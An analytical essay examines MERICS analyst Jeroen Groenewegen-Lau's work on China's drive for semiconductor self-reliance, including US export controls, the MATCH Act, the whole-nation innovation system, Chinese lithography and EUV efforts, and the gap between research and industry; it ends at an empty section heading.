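# Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau on China's Drive for Chip Self-Reliance under US Export Controls

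## The analyst, the export controls and the meaning of self-reliance

Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau is an analyst of Chinese science and technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin research institute. He spent more than ten years in China, holds a master's degree in Chinese languages and cultures from Leiden, and wrote his doctoral dissertation on Chinese popular music. In 2017 he set up the research on education, science and innovation at China Policy, a Beijing consultancy, and led it until December 2020, according to his biography at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. He then headed the science, technology and innovation program at MERICS. By mid-2026 the MERICS topic page *Industrial Policy and Technology* listed him as lead analyst, covering strategic emerging industries, research collaboration and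 technology transfer.

Chips are not on that list. The page lists semiconductors under his colleague Antonia Hmaidi. In March 2026, Wendy Chang wrote the MERICS comment on Beijing's handling of Nvidia's chips, while he wrote about the drug company AstraZeneca. Groenewegen-Lau has published no study devoted to chips. He studies the system that is supposed to produce them, including the "whole-nation" effort to direct researchers and firms at technological bottlenecks. That effort is meant to achieve self-reliance, which means command of key technologies so that no foreign government can cut China off.

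Groenewegen-Lau works mostly from texts. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) bases its analysis on "close readings" of high-level Chinese policy documents and commentaries. This method is good for learning what Chinese leaders want and how their wording shifts, but poor for learning whether a factory in Shanghai can deliver. An earlier and longer report, *Controlling the Innovation Chain* (Groenewegen-Lau and Laha, 2023), also draws on records of 5,262 state research projects and a dataset of state laboratories. That evidence is limited too, because China's science ministry stopped publishing the funding of individual projects in 2018. The US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research supported the 2023 report, which advises European companies and universities. This funding does not discredit the report, but it came from the government that wrote the export controls.

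### Making an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Making one involves designing it, fabricating it and connecting it to fast memory, and foreign firms control key steps at every stage.

Engineers first lay out the circuit with specialized software. Hmaidi (2024), in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, names Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics as the dominant suppliers, all Western companies that use US technology. Huawei, the telecommunications company behind China's Ascend AI chips, announced in March 2023 that it would work with Chinese firms on software for 14-nanometer chips. The nanometer figure refers to a manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means a denser circuit. The newest chips were then at 3 nanometers.

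A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuit on a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. Machines deposit a thin film and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the pattern for that layer onto the coating. Other machines etch away the areas the pattern leaves unprotected, or implant ions to change how the silicon conducts. Instruments check the result before the cycle starts again.

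Lithography is the tightest bottleneck. Three companies sell lithography machines: ASML of the Netherlands, and Canon and Nikon of Japan. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it has never been able to sell them to China. In 2003, Chinese officials assigned a Shanghai company, SMEE, to build a domestic machine. In 2024, SMEE's products could print 90-nanometer chips, a level Hmaidi dates to roughly twenty years earlier.

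China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has found a way around part of this. Older ASML machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the better ones, the immersion machines, shine it through a film of water to sharpen the image. SMIC splits one dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn, a technique with the name multipatterning. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error. SMIC has nonetheless made 7-nanometer chips this way, including AI chips for Huawei, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

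A finished processor is of little use for AI without memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips and wires them together vertically, through the silicon. Advanced packaging then mounts these stacks next to the processor on a shared base. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market, and in late 2024 Huawei was still buying from them, mainly from Samsung. The CSIS report cites an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that HBM accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

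### The controls since 2022

Washington had already targeted individual companies. In 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of firms that US suppliers may not freely sell to, and in 2020 it added SMIC. That year it also stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips to Huawei's designs.

The October 7, 2022 rules applied to China as a whole. They restricted sales of chips that train and run advanced AI models, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and sales of US equipment to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. Restricting the chips alone would have achieved little if China could still buy the machines to make them. The October 17, 2023 update covered more technologies and countries, and it stopped Chinese companies from buying AI chips through subsidiaries abroad.

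Memory exports stayed largely unrestricted for another year, and Chinese firms bought large volumes of HBM. The rules of December 2, 2024 ended that. Any HBM that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its package now needs a license, which the US government refuses by default. In practice, the newest HBM that China may still buy is HBM2, a generation from 2016, and only under tight conditions. The same rules added 140 entities to the Entity List and restricted more of the tools needed for multipatterning. The US also claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made chip equipment that contains even one chip made with US tools, but exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls.

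ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* observes that the government has made no substantive update to the chip controls since then. Instead, it has fought over particular products. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance warning that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export law, because the chips had probably been made with US technology. Nvidia's H20, which the company had weakened to meet the 2023 limits, required an export license from April 2025, but by that summer Washington had agreed to grant licenses. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, and a formal rule followed in January 2026.

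Congress, by contrast, is considering tighter controls. The MATCH Act reached the House on April 2, 2026 and cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), tells the administration to seek matching controls from allied countries that supply chip equipment, including a policy of refusing licenses for exports to certain facilities and for servicing machines there. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days before Washington imposed its own rules on their equipment. (Xinhua is Chinese state media, but its account draws on a Dutch minister's statements to parliament.) The bill would also ban all exports of immersion DUV machines to China,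 while current rules restrict only some of them, according to van Gerven's *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026). SMIC relies on these machines to work around the EUV rules.

As of December 5, 2026, the MATCH Act is still a bill. Its backers have tied it to the annual defense authorization, a plan reported in July by *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on the site of the Office of Senator Banks. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) predicts a vote in mid-December and gives the bill almost no chance of defeat while it stays tied to the defense authorization. Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the proposal "extremely unwise" on December 2. He has since announced that he will appeal directly to Congress,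 according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

### Self-reliance is not self-sufficiency

English-language writing on China blurs the distinction between self-reliance and self-sufficiency, partly because of how the official slogan, 自立自强, is translated. Groenewegen-Lau renders it as "self-reliance and self-empowerment", while Hmaidi writes "self-sufficient". Self-reliance describes a position of security, while self-sufficiency suggests a quantity that is easier to check, the share of China's chip demand that production in China meets.

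By that measure China has missed its goals by a wide margin. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 aimed for 40 percent domestic chips by 2020, and in 2019 the government raised the target to 58 percent. The actual share in 2020 was 16 percent, according to Hmaidi. The target for the end of 2025 was 70 percent, and domestic chips reached about 30 percent of consumption that year, as Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell report in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. If the 16 and 30 percent figures measure the same thing, which is not certain, the share almost doubled in five years but remained less than half the target.

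These numbers are a poor measure of self-reliance. A share of output counts a cheap washing-machine controller the same as a data-center processor, or weights them only by price. It can include chips from foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an. It also doesn't show how much domestic chips depend on foreign suppliers. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of September 2023 ran on a processor that Huawei designed and SMIC made at 7 nanometers. That processor counts as a clear success in a self-sufficiency statistic. But the phone's memory came from a stockpile of South Korean chips, and SMIC's 7-nanometer production depends on Dutch lithography machines, so a supplier's government could still do a great deal of damage.

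China could also gain security without gaining much share. If its firms could make the few items that foreigners are able to withhold, it would be far safer, even if it still imported ordinary chips in large quantities. This is closer to what Groenewegen-Lau and Laha mean by self-reliance, which they describe as security and the breaking of foreign "strangleholds".

### Did the controls cause the push?

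Groenewegen-Lau disputes the view that Washington brought China's chip drive on itself. He points out that Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in key and core digital technologies at a cybersecurity conference in April 2016, "predating U.S. sanctions by several years".

Xi spoke in April 2016, well before the Huawei listing of 2019 and the controls of 2022, but after some earlier US restrictions. The United States had blocked Intel processors for Chinese supercomputing centers in 2015, and in March 2016 it restricted exports to the telecommunications company ZTE. Still, the state's main chip investment fund dates from 2014 and Made in China 2025 from 2015. Hmaidi goes back further, to the technology embargo that followed the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, which helped persuade Beijing that it needed its own core information technologies. This history supports Groenewegen-Lau on the order of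 events, but it also suggests that foreign restrictions have long contributed to China's ambition for self-reliance.

The CSIS article on localization seems at first to disagree with him. It finds that the controls have "clearly accelerated" the drive, and its explanation is plausible. For decades the government pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but most declined because foreign chips were better. Once companies could lose their foreign supply overnight, they began to see the inferior domestic chips as insurance. The article's best evidence concerns chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers held 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025, passing the official target of 30 percent, though the growth probably came from tools for older generations of chips.

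It is harder to say how much of this the controls explain. The article acknowledges that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of localization, and some of its evidence is weak. It notes that China's chip output fell 9.8 percent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the rules were introduced in October and can hardly account for a whole year's decline. Public funding, estimated at $150 billion since 2014, and direct government orders also contributed. In 2024, for example, the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

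The acceleration seems to have begun before the country-wide controls of 2022, which probably reinforced a shift that was already under way. Hmaidi agrees that private companies, which had ignored earlier campaigns, are now on board, but she mostly credits the example of Huawei, which lost its access to Western technology before those controls existed. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha likewise write that urgency rose after 2018, when it became clear that the United States could cut Chinese firms off. They are describing the innovation system as a whole, however, and Groenewegen-Lau has taken no public position on how much the controls sped up localization in chips.

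So the two claims are compatible, provided the controls changed the pace and not the goal. *China’s AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024) says much the same: American restrictions led China's leaders to "stand firm" on objectives that "are not new". I̶t̶

 needs one amendment, and Groenewegen-Lau and Laha supply it. They find that security increasingly drives the effort to join research to industry, where economic growth had once been the main motive. The stated goal stayed in place while the reason for pursuing it changed, and the reason affects what China will pay. A government after growth has no cause to make its companies buy worse chips. A government afraid of being cut off does.

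If the export controls alone had been driving the push for self-reliance, it should have eased when Washington reversed course and loosened them on the H200. Instead, the CSIS article reports, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports. The boycott was not total, since by March 2026 Chang was writing about Beijing's decision to take H200s. This is also not a clean test, because the rules on the H20 had flipped twice in a few months, giving buyers good reason to distrust any reopening.

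The MATCH Act may provide another. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argues in WNL's *Europarlemtariër Groothuis waarschuwt voor Amerikaanse chipwet* (2026) that the bill could backfire by spurring China to develop its own chipmaking machines. China has been trying to do that since at least 2003, but the bill could change how many Chinese fabs are willing to use a domestic machine while it is still worse than ASML's.

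## What the whole-nation system is and whether it concentrates resources

A party commission under Xi Jinping adopted the official definition of the whole-nation system (新型举国体制) in September 2022. Cheung (2025) translates it at length in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*. The definition describes an "organizational model and operating mechanism" that targets core technologies, leaves the decisive role in allocating resources to the market, and makes better use of the government. It leaves most of the important questions open, including which bottlenecks come first and who is in charge of them.

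### The nuclear model and its revival

Groenewegen-Lau traces the whole-nation system to the crash programs that gave Mao's China nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles within a few years, even though the split with the Soviet Union had cut off its main source of technology. He dates these programs to the late 1960s and early 1970s, which is a little late because China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. Cheung says the effort began in the mid-1950s and that the Central Special Commission, which ran it, dates from 1962.

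Cheung writes that China was then so poor it had to be extremely selective. A small number of projects received major funding, most of it for nuclear deterrence. The research was often original, but China produced few of the weapons it had designed.

The idea returned in October 2019, when the party's Central Committee called for a "new-style" version. The Five-Year Plan for 2021–25 made it part of "the battle for key and core technologies". In March 2023 Xi set up the Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee it, much as Mao's commission had overseen the bomb. He also made the science ministry the new commission's supporting agency. Groenewegen-Lau regards this as a break with the reforms that began in the late 1970s, which took politics out of science and gave markets and local officials more say over resources.

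The large private sector sets the new system apart from the old one. Unlike Mao's planners, who could order an institute to build a bomb, Xi's planners need companies like Huawei that have their own customers and money. They try to enlist these companies through incentives, regulation and political steering. Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, describe a "tournament-like system" in which firms compete for things the state controls, such as credit, land and energy. Winners get preferential access to several of these at once. One of the paper's three case studies, on advanced semiconductors, is the closest Groenewegen-Lau has come to a study of chips. He and his co-authors do not try to measure whether the policies work.

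### Export sales as medals

The Chinese also call their Olympic program a whole-nation system, and Groenewegen-Lau uses it to explain the industrial one. Both combine training and grassroots contests with several rounds of national selection, and both aim to beat foreign competitors. The state leaves daily organization and refereeing to partners it trusts. But it does not trust what local officials report about their own companies, so it needs an outside measure of performance. It judges athletes by medals and companies by export sales, and a firm that sells well abroad looks more worthy of state support. Beijing also gauges companies at home by letting foreign firms such as Apple and Tesla sell in China under controlled conditions and watching how their Chinese rivals do against them.

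This works for phones and cars but less well for chips, to which he does not apply it. A Chinese lithography machine is meant to keep Chinese fabs running if ASML can no longer serve them, and it can do that without a single foreign buyer. Export controls also rule out a domestic comparison for the most advanced machines, because no Chinese fab has an ASML EUV machine. Chinese engineers can still compare a domestic DUV machine, which uses older technology, with a Dutch one, since China provided about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). For EUV, Beijing has to rely much more on reports from its own project teams, a reliance the Olympic method is meant to avoid.

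### The argument about concentration

Party leaders like to say that socialism allows China to "concentrate power to do great things". Groenewegen-Lau doubts that the whole-nation system does this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To concentrate resources, a state has to choose a handful of technologies, put a named organization in charge of each, and supply money to match.
2. The public record contains no current, authoritative list of priority technologies.
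3. It contains no list of the organizations in charge either.
4. Research funding, investment, publications and patents show no clear priority.
5. The best outside attempt to reconstruct the priorities finds around 50 technologies, which is too many, and the areas are too broad.
6. So public evidence does not show that Beijing is concentrating the nation's resources.

He bases the requirements in step 1 on how China has run such efforts before. Its 16 science and technology "megaprojects" for 2006–20 produced the BeiDou navigation satellites, Huawei's 5G and the C919 airliner. A military research organization supervised the satellites, a state-affiliated think tank supervised 5G, and a state-owned company supervised the airliner. The government announced 15 more megaprojects for 2016–20 and added artificial intelligence in 2017. Beijing never published the 2021–35 science plan that should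 have given further details, so the public record ends just as the whole-nation system gets going.

The best substitute for an official list is a set of 35 "stranglehold" technologies, which China must get from abroad and could be denied. The state-affiliated newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published the set in 2018, with an article on each technology. Groenewegen-Lau mistakenly dates it to 2016 in his text, but his own endnote gives 2018, as do Cheung and *35 key stranglehold technologies*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The education ministry later summarized the series and put lithography machines at the top.

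The mistake does not weaken his argument, because a list from 2018 still predates the 2019 revival, and it came from journalists. CSET calls the series a notable exception, since official documents rarely specify which core technologies foreigners control. The list is also out of date. Chinese media reviewed it in 2023 and found that only 14 of the 35 vulnerabilities remained, according to Cheung, though state media have an obvious interest in that result.

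The figure of 50 comes from Naughton, Xiao and Xu's *The Trajectory of China's Industrial Policies* (2023), as summarized by Groenewegen-Lau. They write that China seems to be "trying to do everything at once", and they attribute this to a change in planners' thinking. In the years after 2006, planners picked sectors that promised growth. Later they came to see the new technologies as one connected wave and to believe that whichever country mastered it would dominate, so they thought security required a push on all of them.

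Fear of being cut off should also make the list longer because Washington decides what to withhold, so Beijing cannot know in advance which technologies it can safely neglect. This is a good reason, independent of the documents, to expect that Groenewegen-Lau is right.

His claim about funding has the least support. The brief gives no figures or source for it. The project records behind his 2023 report with Laha cannot support it either, because their funding figures stop in 2018, before the revival.

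His Olympic comparison also raises a problem he does not discuss. A sports program trains many athletes and narrows the field later. If competition among Chinese firms works the same way, Beijing could start with 50 priorities and still end up concentrating resources on a few winners. To detect that, researchers would need to track individual companies, and Huawei would be the obvious one to start with.

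### Chips as a test

By Groenewegen-Lau's criteria, chips come closer to being a concentrated priority than most fields. The state's main chip fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, serves one named industry and has its own money. He lists it, along with high-speed rail and the megaprojects, among the precedents that the scholars Yutao Sun and Cong Cao point to. But "integrated circuits" covers everything from design software to memory, so the objection that the areas are too broad applies here as well. We can't infer from the fund's existence whether lithography takes priority over, say, etching.

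Lithography has had a designated company, SMEE, since 2003. Its slow progress suggests that putting someone in charge does not guarantee much.

The state now seems to be trying a different arrangement. In July 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was leading an effort to produce immersion DUV machines. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of seven billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with a Huawei-backed equipment maker. The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

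This looks like concentration in the ordinary sense, because rival teams now work under one state owner. Aishengna was also founded only five months after the Central Science and Technology Commission, although the timing may be a coincidence. The evidence is thin, because the claim about the merged teams comes from one anonymous source, who also told Reuters that the machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's.

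The numbers are also small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the flagship Chinese machine uses lenses the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. If the report is right, China has brought its teams together but has not yet escaped the stranglehold.

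### The EUV prototype

The strongest evidence for concentration became public in December 2025, almost two years after Groenewegen-Lau's brief. Fanny Potkin's Reuters investigation, *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, described a secret project to build an EUV machine. Former ASML engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had reverse-engineered the Dutch company's machines and completed a prototype in early 2025.

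An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin becomes a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light, and very precise mirrors focus that light. The Chinese prototype could generate the light, but by December 2025 it had not produced a working chip. It lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers had struggled to get optics like those Zeiss makes. The prototype also filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced models are about the size of a school bus.

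The project's organization is the part most relevant to Groenewegen-Lau's argument. The government runs the project as part of a semiconductor strategy under Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei helps coordinate a network of companies and state research institutes that involves thousands of engineers. A drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, which began in 2019, offered signing bonuses of three to five million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Some recruits worked under false names. An institute in Changchun found a way to feed the light into the optical system. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles lithography components while a camera films each desk. The project fits the description of a concentrated effort in step 1 rather well, because it has one clear target, a coordinator, a senior political patron and apparently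 plenty of money.

It had still not led to a usable machine by late 2026. In July The Straits Times described the prototype as years from production, and in August James still called it a prototype "with no chips". WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that in October Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV tools but gave no timetable. Yu at least spoke on the record, whereas Potkin had relied on anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the government had answered her.

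Also in October, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source that it claimed was 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the prototype had an output of 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. That output is far below what commercial chipmaking requires, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, one of the specialists Jo interviewed, points out that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity attracts funding. If Langdao Silex is working separately from the Shenzhen team, China has competing efforts even in the technology where it appears most focused.

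Forecasts differ widely, partly because they refer to different milestones. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Potkin that 2030 was more realistic. Production on a commercial scale is much harder. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, and at that pace a Chinese prototype from 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2043. Copying an existing machine should be faster. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses the late 2030s as its anchor for commercial-scale EUV machines. The experts in Jo's article doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years.

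### Whether a secret program refutes the argument

Groenewegen-Lau wrote that "public information does not support the idea" of a shortlist on which Beijing concentrates resources. Taken literally, this statement is only about public information, so a project that was secret at the time cannot make it false.

But he also writes that Chinese innovation policy "is still fragmented", which is a claim about China. That conclusion follows from the missing list only if real priorities show up in public. The Shenzhen project shows that they don't always, even for the machine that matters most to advanced chipmaking. Beijing has more reason to classify work on a technology the more it matters to national security, so someone who reads published policy documents will tend to miss the highest priorities first. Groenewegen-Lau nearly admits this when he notes how hard it has become for outsiders to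 read the outcome of lobbying in Beijing.

Other public sources would have helped. A team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The Changchun institute's website advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with PhDs. These sources would not have revealed the prototype, but they did show where the effort was going. They suggest that high-level policy documents are the problem, more than open sources in general.

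However, one secret project does not show that Beijing has a short list, since it could be running dozens of similar projects. Concentrating resources means giving some fields less so that others can have more, and the reporting on Shenzhen does not identify any field that lost money or engineers to EUV.

### Central direction without selection

Cheung, whose report appeared shortly before the Reuters investigation, sees much stronger direction from the top. Ding Xuexiang sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and was Xi's chief of staff for ten years. By mid-2024 more than ten provinces had set up their own science commissions, many led jointly by the provincial party secretary and the governor. State-owned companies lead two dozen national "innovation consortia" of universities, research institutes and private firms.

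Cheung also documents how little is public about the commission. Apart from Ding's role, the government has not published its membership, although the natural resources ministry has disclosed that the minister is a member. The science minister, Yin Hejun, reported in 2024 that the commission had approved several major projects, but only one, on the deep earth and mineral resources, had become public by the time Cheung wrote.

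Cheung and Groenewegen-Lau are fairly close on whether the system concentrates resources. Cheung counts selectivity as a core feature of the Mao-era model but argues that it later gave way to a drive to become strong and do things on a grander scale. China built 33 big science facilities between 1960 and 2010, and by his estimate it would have more than 70 by the end of 2025. A government can direct more work without concentrating its resources on a few goals. The two differ in how much they expect from the system. Cheung thinks it could make China a formidable challenger if research and industry come together, while Groenewegen-Lau puts more weight on the gap between research and industry, the "two-layers" problem.

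Official language on chips has become stronger since Groenewegen-Lau's 2024 brief. When the party presented its outline for the next Five-Year Plan in October 2025, Yin named semiconductors among the key technologies that needed more effort. The March 2026 plan promises "extraordinary measures" for chips. Groenewegen-Lau studies this kind of text, and it is better public evidence that chips are a priority than anything he could cite in 2024. But the phrase does not put anyone in charge or commit a specific sum.

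Even if he is right that Beijing does not concentrate its resources, chips are not necessarily short of money. Mao's China had to deny other fields money to build a bomb, but today's China is rich enough to fund chips generously along with many other priorities. A larger share of the budget may not do much to speed up progress in precision optics, which Potkin describes as the main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags.

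## Where he sees the push succeed and where he sees it fail

Groenewegen-Lau looks to the innovation chain, the sequence from basic research through development to mass production, to explain why some Chinese technologies advance quickly while others stall. Money alone does not explain the difference. Beijing adopted the idea of an innovation chain in its 2016 Innovation-Driven Development Strategy and has tried to align the steps ever since. In his view, China is strong at both ends of the chain and weak in the middle.

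### From zero to 100

Groenewegen-Lau describes innovation on a scale where going from zero to one means inventing something new and going from one to 100 means scaling it up. He sees China doing well near zero, where researchers write papers and file patents, and near 100, where factories mass-produce proven products. It struggles around one, where the work is to turn an invention into a working product and start making it in quantity.

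As evidence of strength at the early end, he cites China's growing share of the world's most-cited papers and patents. For the late end, he points to solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, smartphones and drones, where local entrepreneurs and Chinese returning from abroad built on ideas and components from elsewhere. His evidence for the weak middle is that total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital) hasn't grown along with the papers, as he reasons it should have if Chinese research were reaching Chinese industry.

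The productivity argument is the weakest of these. The figures fit his account but do little to establish it. Building apartments nobody needs also lowers total factor productivity, and new research can take decades to affect it. The measure covers the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about any one industry.

### The two-layers problem

The Chinese term for the gap is 两张皮 (literally "two skins"), which he translates as the "two-layers" problem. Universities and research institutes form one layer and industry the other, and people in both have good reasons to stay where they are.

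A state robotics laboratory in Shenyang that Groenewegen-Lau and Laha describe illustrates the research side. Its first official evaluation, in 2012, rated it "good", and to improve that rating it had to publish more in journals covered by the Science Citation Index. In 2017 the lab claimed 149 papers, 64 of them in such journals, and its rating rose to "excellent". A year earlier its director had told an interviewer that the lab's mission was not to provide industry with mature technologies. A researcher who spent two years making a robot arm reliable enough for a car plant would have done little for the lab's rating. Beijing recognized the problem and signaled in 2020 that it would move away from the index as a measure.

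Groenewegen-Lau says companies tend to avoid risky basic research because they see it as the state's job, especially in sectors of national strategic importance. This hurts chip development. The more important Beijing says a technology is, the more companies can expect the government to fund the risky research. He gives no figures for this, and Huawei, which has a role in the EUV project, is an obvious exception.

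Some Chinese leaders see the weak point elsewhere. Li Keqiang, then premier, said in 2019 that the root cause of the "stranglehold" problem was weak basic research, which is at the zero end of the scale. On that view, China should spend more on laboratories, but if Groenewegen-Lau is right, much of that money will produce more papers that no company uses.

### Why the remedies work slowly

Beijing has tried to close the gap in several ways. In open challenges (揭榜挂帅, "unveiling the list"), officials and companies set a problem and researchers compete to solve it, so research starts from an existing need. Local governments organize innovation associations that pair companies with universities and laboratories. New research institutes, which are state-sponsored but more commercially oriented, help move technology out of the lab. Patent reforms give inventors more ownership of their work, so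 state-employed scientists have a reason to start companies. The government has also placed state key laboratories inside companies, including Huawei and ZTE. It had approved at least 184 of these by 2021, well short of its goal of 270 by 2020.

Groenewegen-Lau calls this approach "piecemeal and slow" and blames the state's effort to centralize control at the same time. He gives the connection only one sentence, but his other work helps explain it. A scientist who owns part of a patent will take it wherever she sees a buyer, even if a ministry wants her to work on a particular bottleneck. Since 2016 Beijing has merged many research funds into one program, and it now asks state laboratories to justify their status by showing how they serve national needs. It also tends to give the job of organizing innovation and nurturing start-ups to what he considers the most conservative institutions available,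 such as military organizations, state-owned companies and old research labs.

These factors could plausibly slow the push, but he offers no measure of speed, such as the number of open challenges that led to a product. Centralization could also help in some cases, since a university and a chip factory that answer to different ministries may need a higher authority to make them cooperate.

### The success he grants

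Groenewegen-Lau thinks Beijing has been "much more successful" at directing industry than at connecting it with research. He and Jacob Gunter, who heads the MERICS program on the economy and industry, explain how the industrial side works in *The Trade-offs of Innovating in China in Times of Global Technology Rivalry* (2025). The state encourages companies to expand production. Larger volumes lower prices and win market share, which brings in revenue for research. Factories also cluster near their suppliers, so companies can change a product quickly, and engineers on the production line find improvements that laboratory researchers would not have looked for. In a 2024 survey of multinationals they cite, 76 percent named their sales teams as a source of innovation ideas in China, while only 55 percent named their research centers.

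This complicates the zero-to-100 scale, in which mass production is the last step. If production itself generates new ideas, strength near 100 can partly offset weakness around one.

In May 2023, Xi Jinping set the goal of a "modernized industrial base" that is complete, advanced and secure. Aiming for completeness is unusual. Richer countries have generally let low-end manufacturing go, but Xi wants China to keep and upgrade traditional industries such as steel and shipbuilding. Groenewegen-Lau considers the modernized industrial base, more than the whole-nation system, the dominant framework for Chinese policymakers pursuing self-reliance. He finds that Chinese policy writers have recently called for consolidating existing leads first, upgrading traditional industry second and accelerating innovation third.

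He attributes the preference partly to Communist orthodoxy and partly to a calculation about leverage. China's power over its trading partners comes less from unique technology than from its ability to make large volumes quickly and cheaply. Western countries already know how to make solar panels and drug ingredients, but replacing Chinese supplies would mean paying more and waiting for factories to be built. That obstacle is economic, unlike ASML's technological hold over China. China would lose its leverage if production moved elsewhere, so Beijing has a reason to keep industries that an economist might tell it to give up.

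Manufacturing's share of China's economy fell by about six percentage points between 2008 and 2020, to 26.3 percent. Beijing raised it by 1.1 points in 2021 and 0.3 in 2022, but Groenewegen-Lau says that debt rose sharply as a result. He adds that the focus on industrial output gives lower priority to other official goals, including higher consumption and lower carbon emissions.

### Where chips fall on the scale

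Mature chips, made with older processes for cars, appliances and machinery, ought to suit these strengths. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter see them following the same path as high-speed rail, 5G equipment and electric vehicles, with Chinese companies catching up to foreign ones and then displacing them. They give no market share figures.

The CSIS figures for 2025 fit his account of where China does well. Domestic chips met 30 percent of Chinese demand, and presumably most of them were mature chips. Chinese toolmakers won 35 percent of their home market, probably with older kinds of equipment. Both shares are far from China's position in solar panels. China still buys most of its chips from foreign suppliers, so it can't gain much leverage by threatening to withhold its own.

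Closer to the frontier, Shanghai Aishengna's handful of immersion DUV machines and the EUV prototype look like examples of the weakness around one on Groenewegen-Lau's scale, though he designed that scale for inventions and China doesn't have to invent lithography.

Groenewegen-Lau wrote in 2024 that the whole-nation approach will do best where China can emulate an established technology, as it did with atomic bombs, navigation satellites, space stations and high-speed rail. He added that lithography equipment "may also fit this mold", which is a large concession about the chip drive.

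There is a good case for a stronger word than "may". Engineers who copy a machine know that it can work and roughly how. Chinese inventors often lack customers who badly need their products, but the export controls have given Chinese toolmakers such customers. The two-layers problem should be less severe when a fab is waiting for the machine.

His precedents differ from lithography in ways that make them less encouraging. China needed its bombs and satellites in small numbers and could accept almost any cost, whereas a lithography machine in a commercial fab has to run day and night and print wafers cheaply with few errors. High-speed trains also have to run every day, but foreign manufacturers brought that technology to China, which ASML cannot do with EUV. State direction may well get China to a machine that prints chips, but it may then be harder to make one that a fab would choose to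 use.

Groenewegen-Lau does not make the same concession for artificial intelligence. He counts it among the "future industries" that need corporate initiative, and in 2024 he thought the whole-nation system was unlikely to encourage entrepreneurs.

### Venture capital and the missing unicorns

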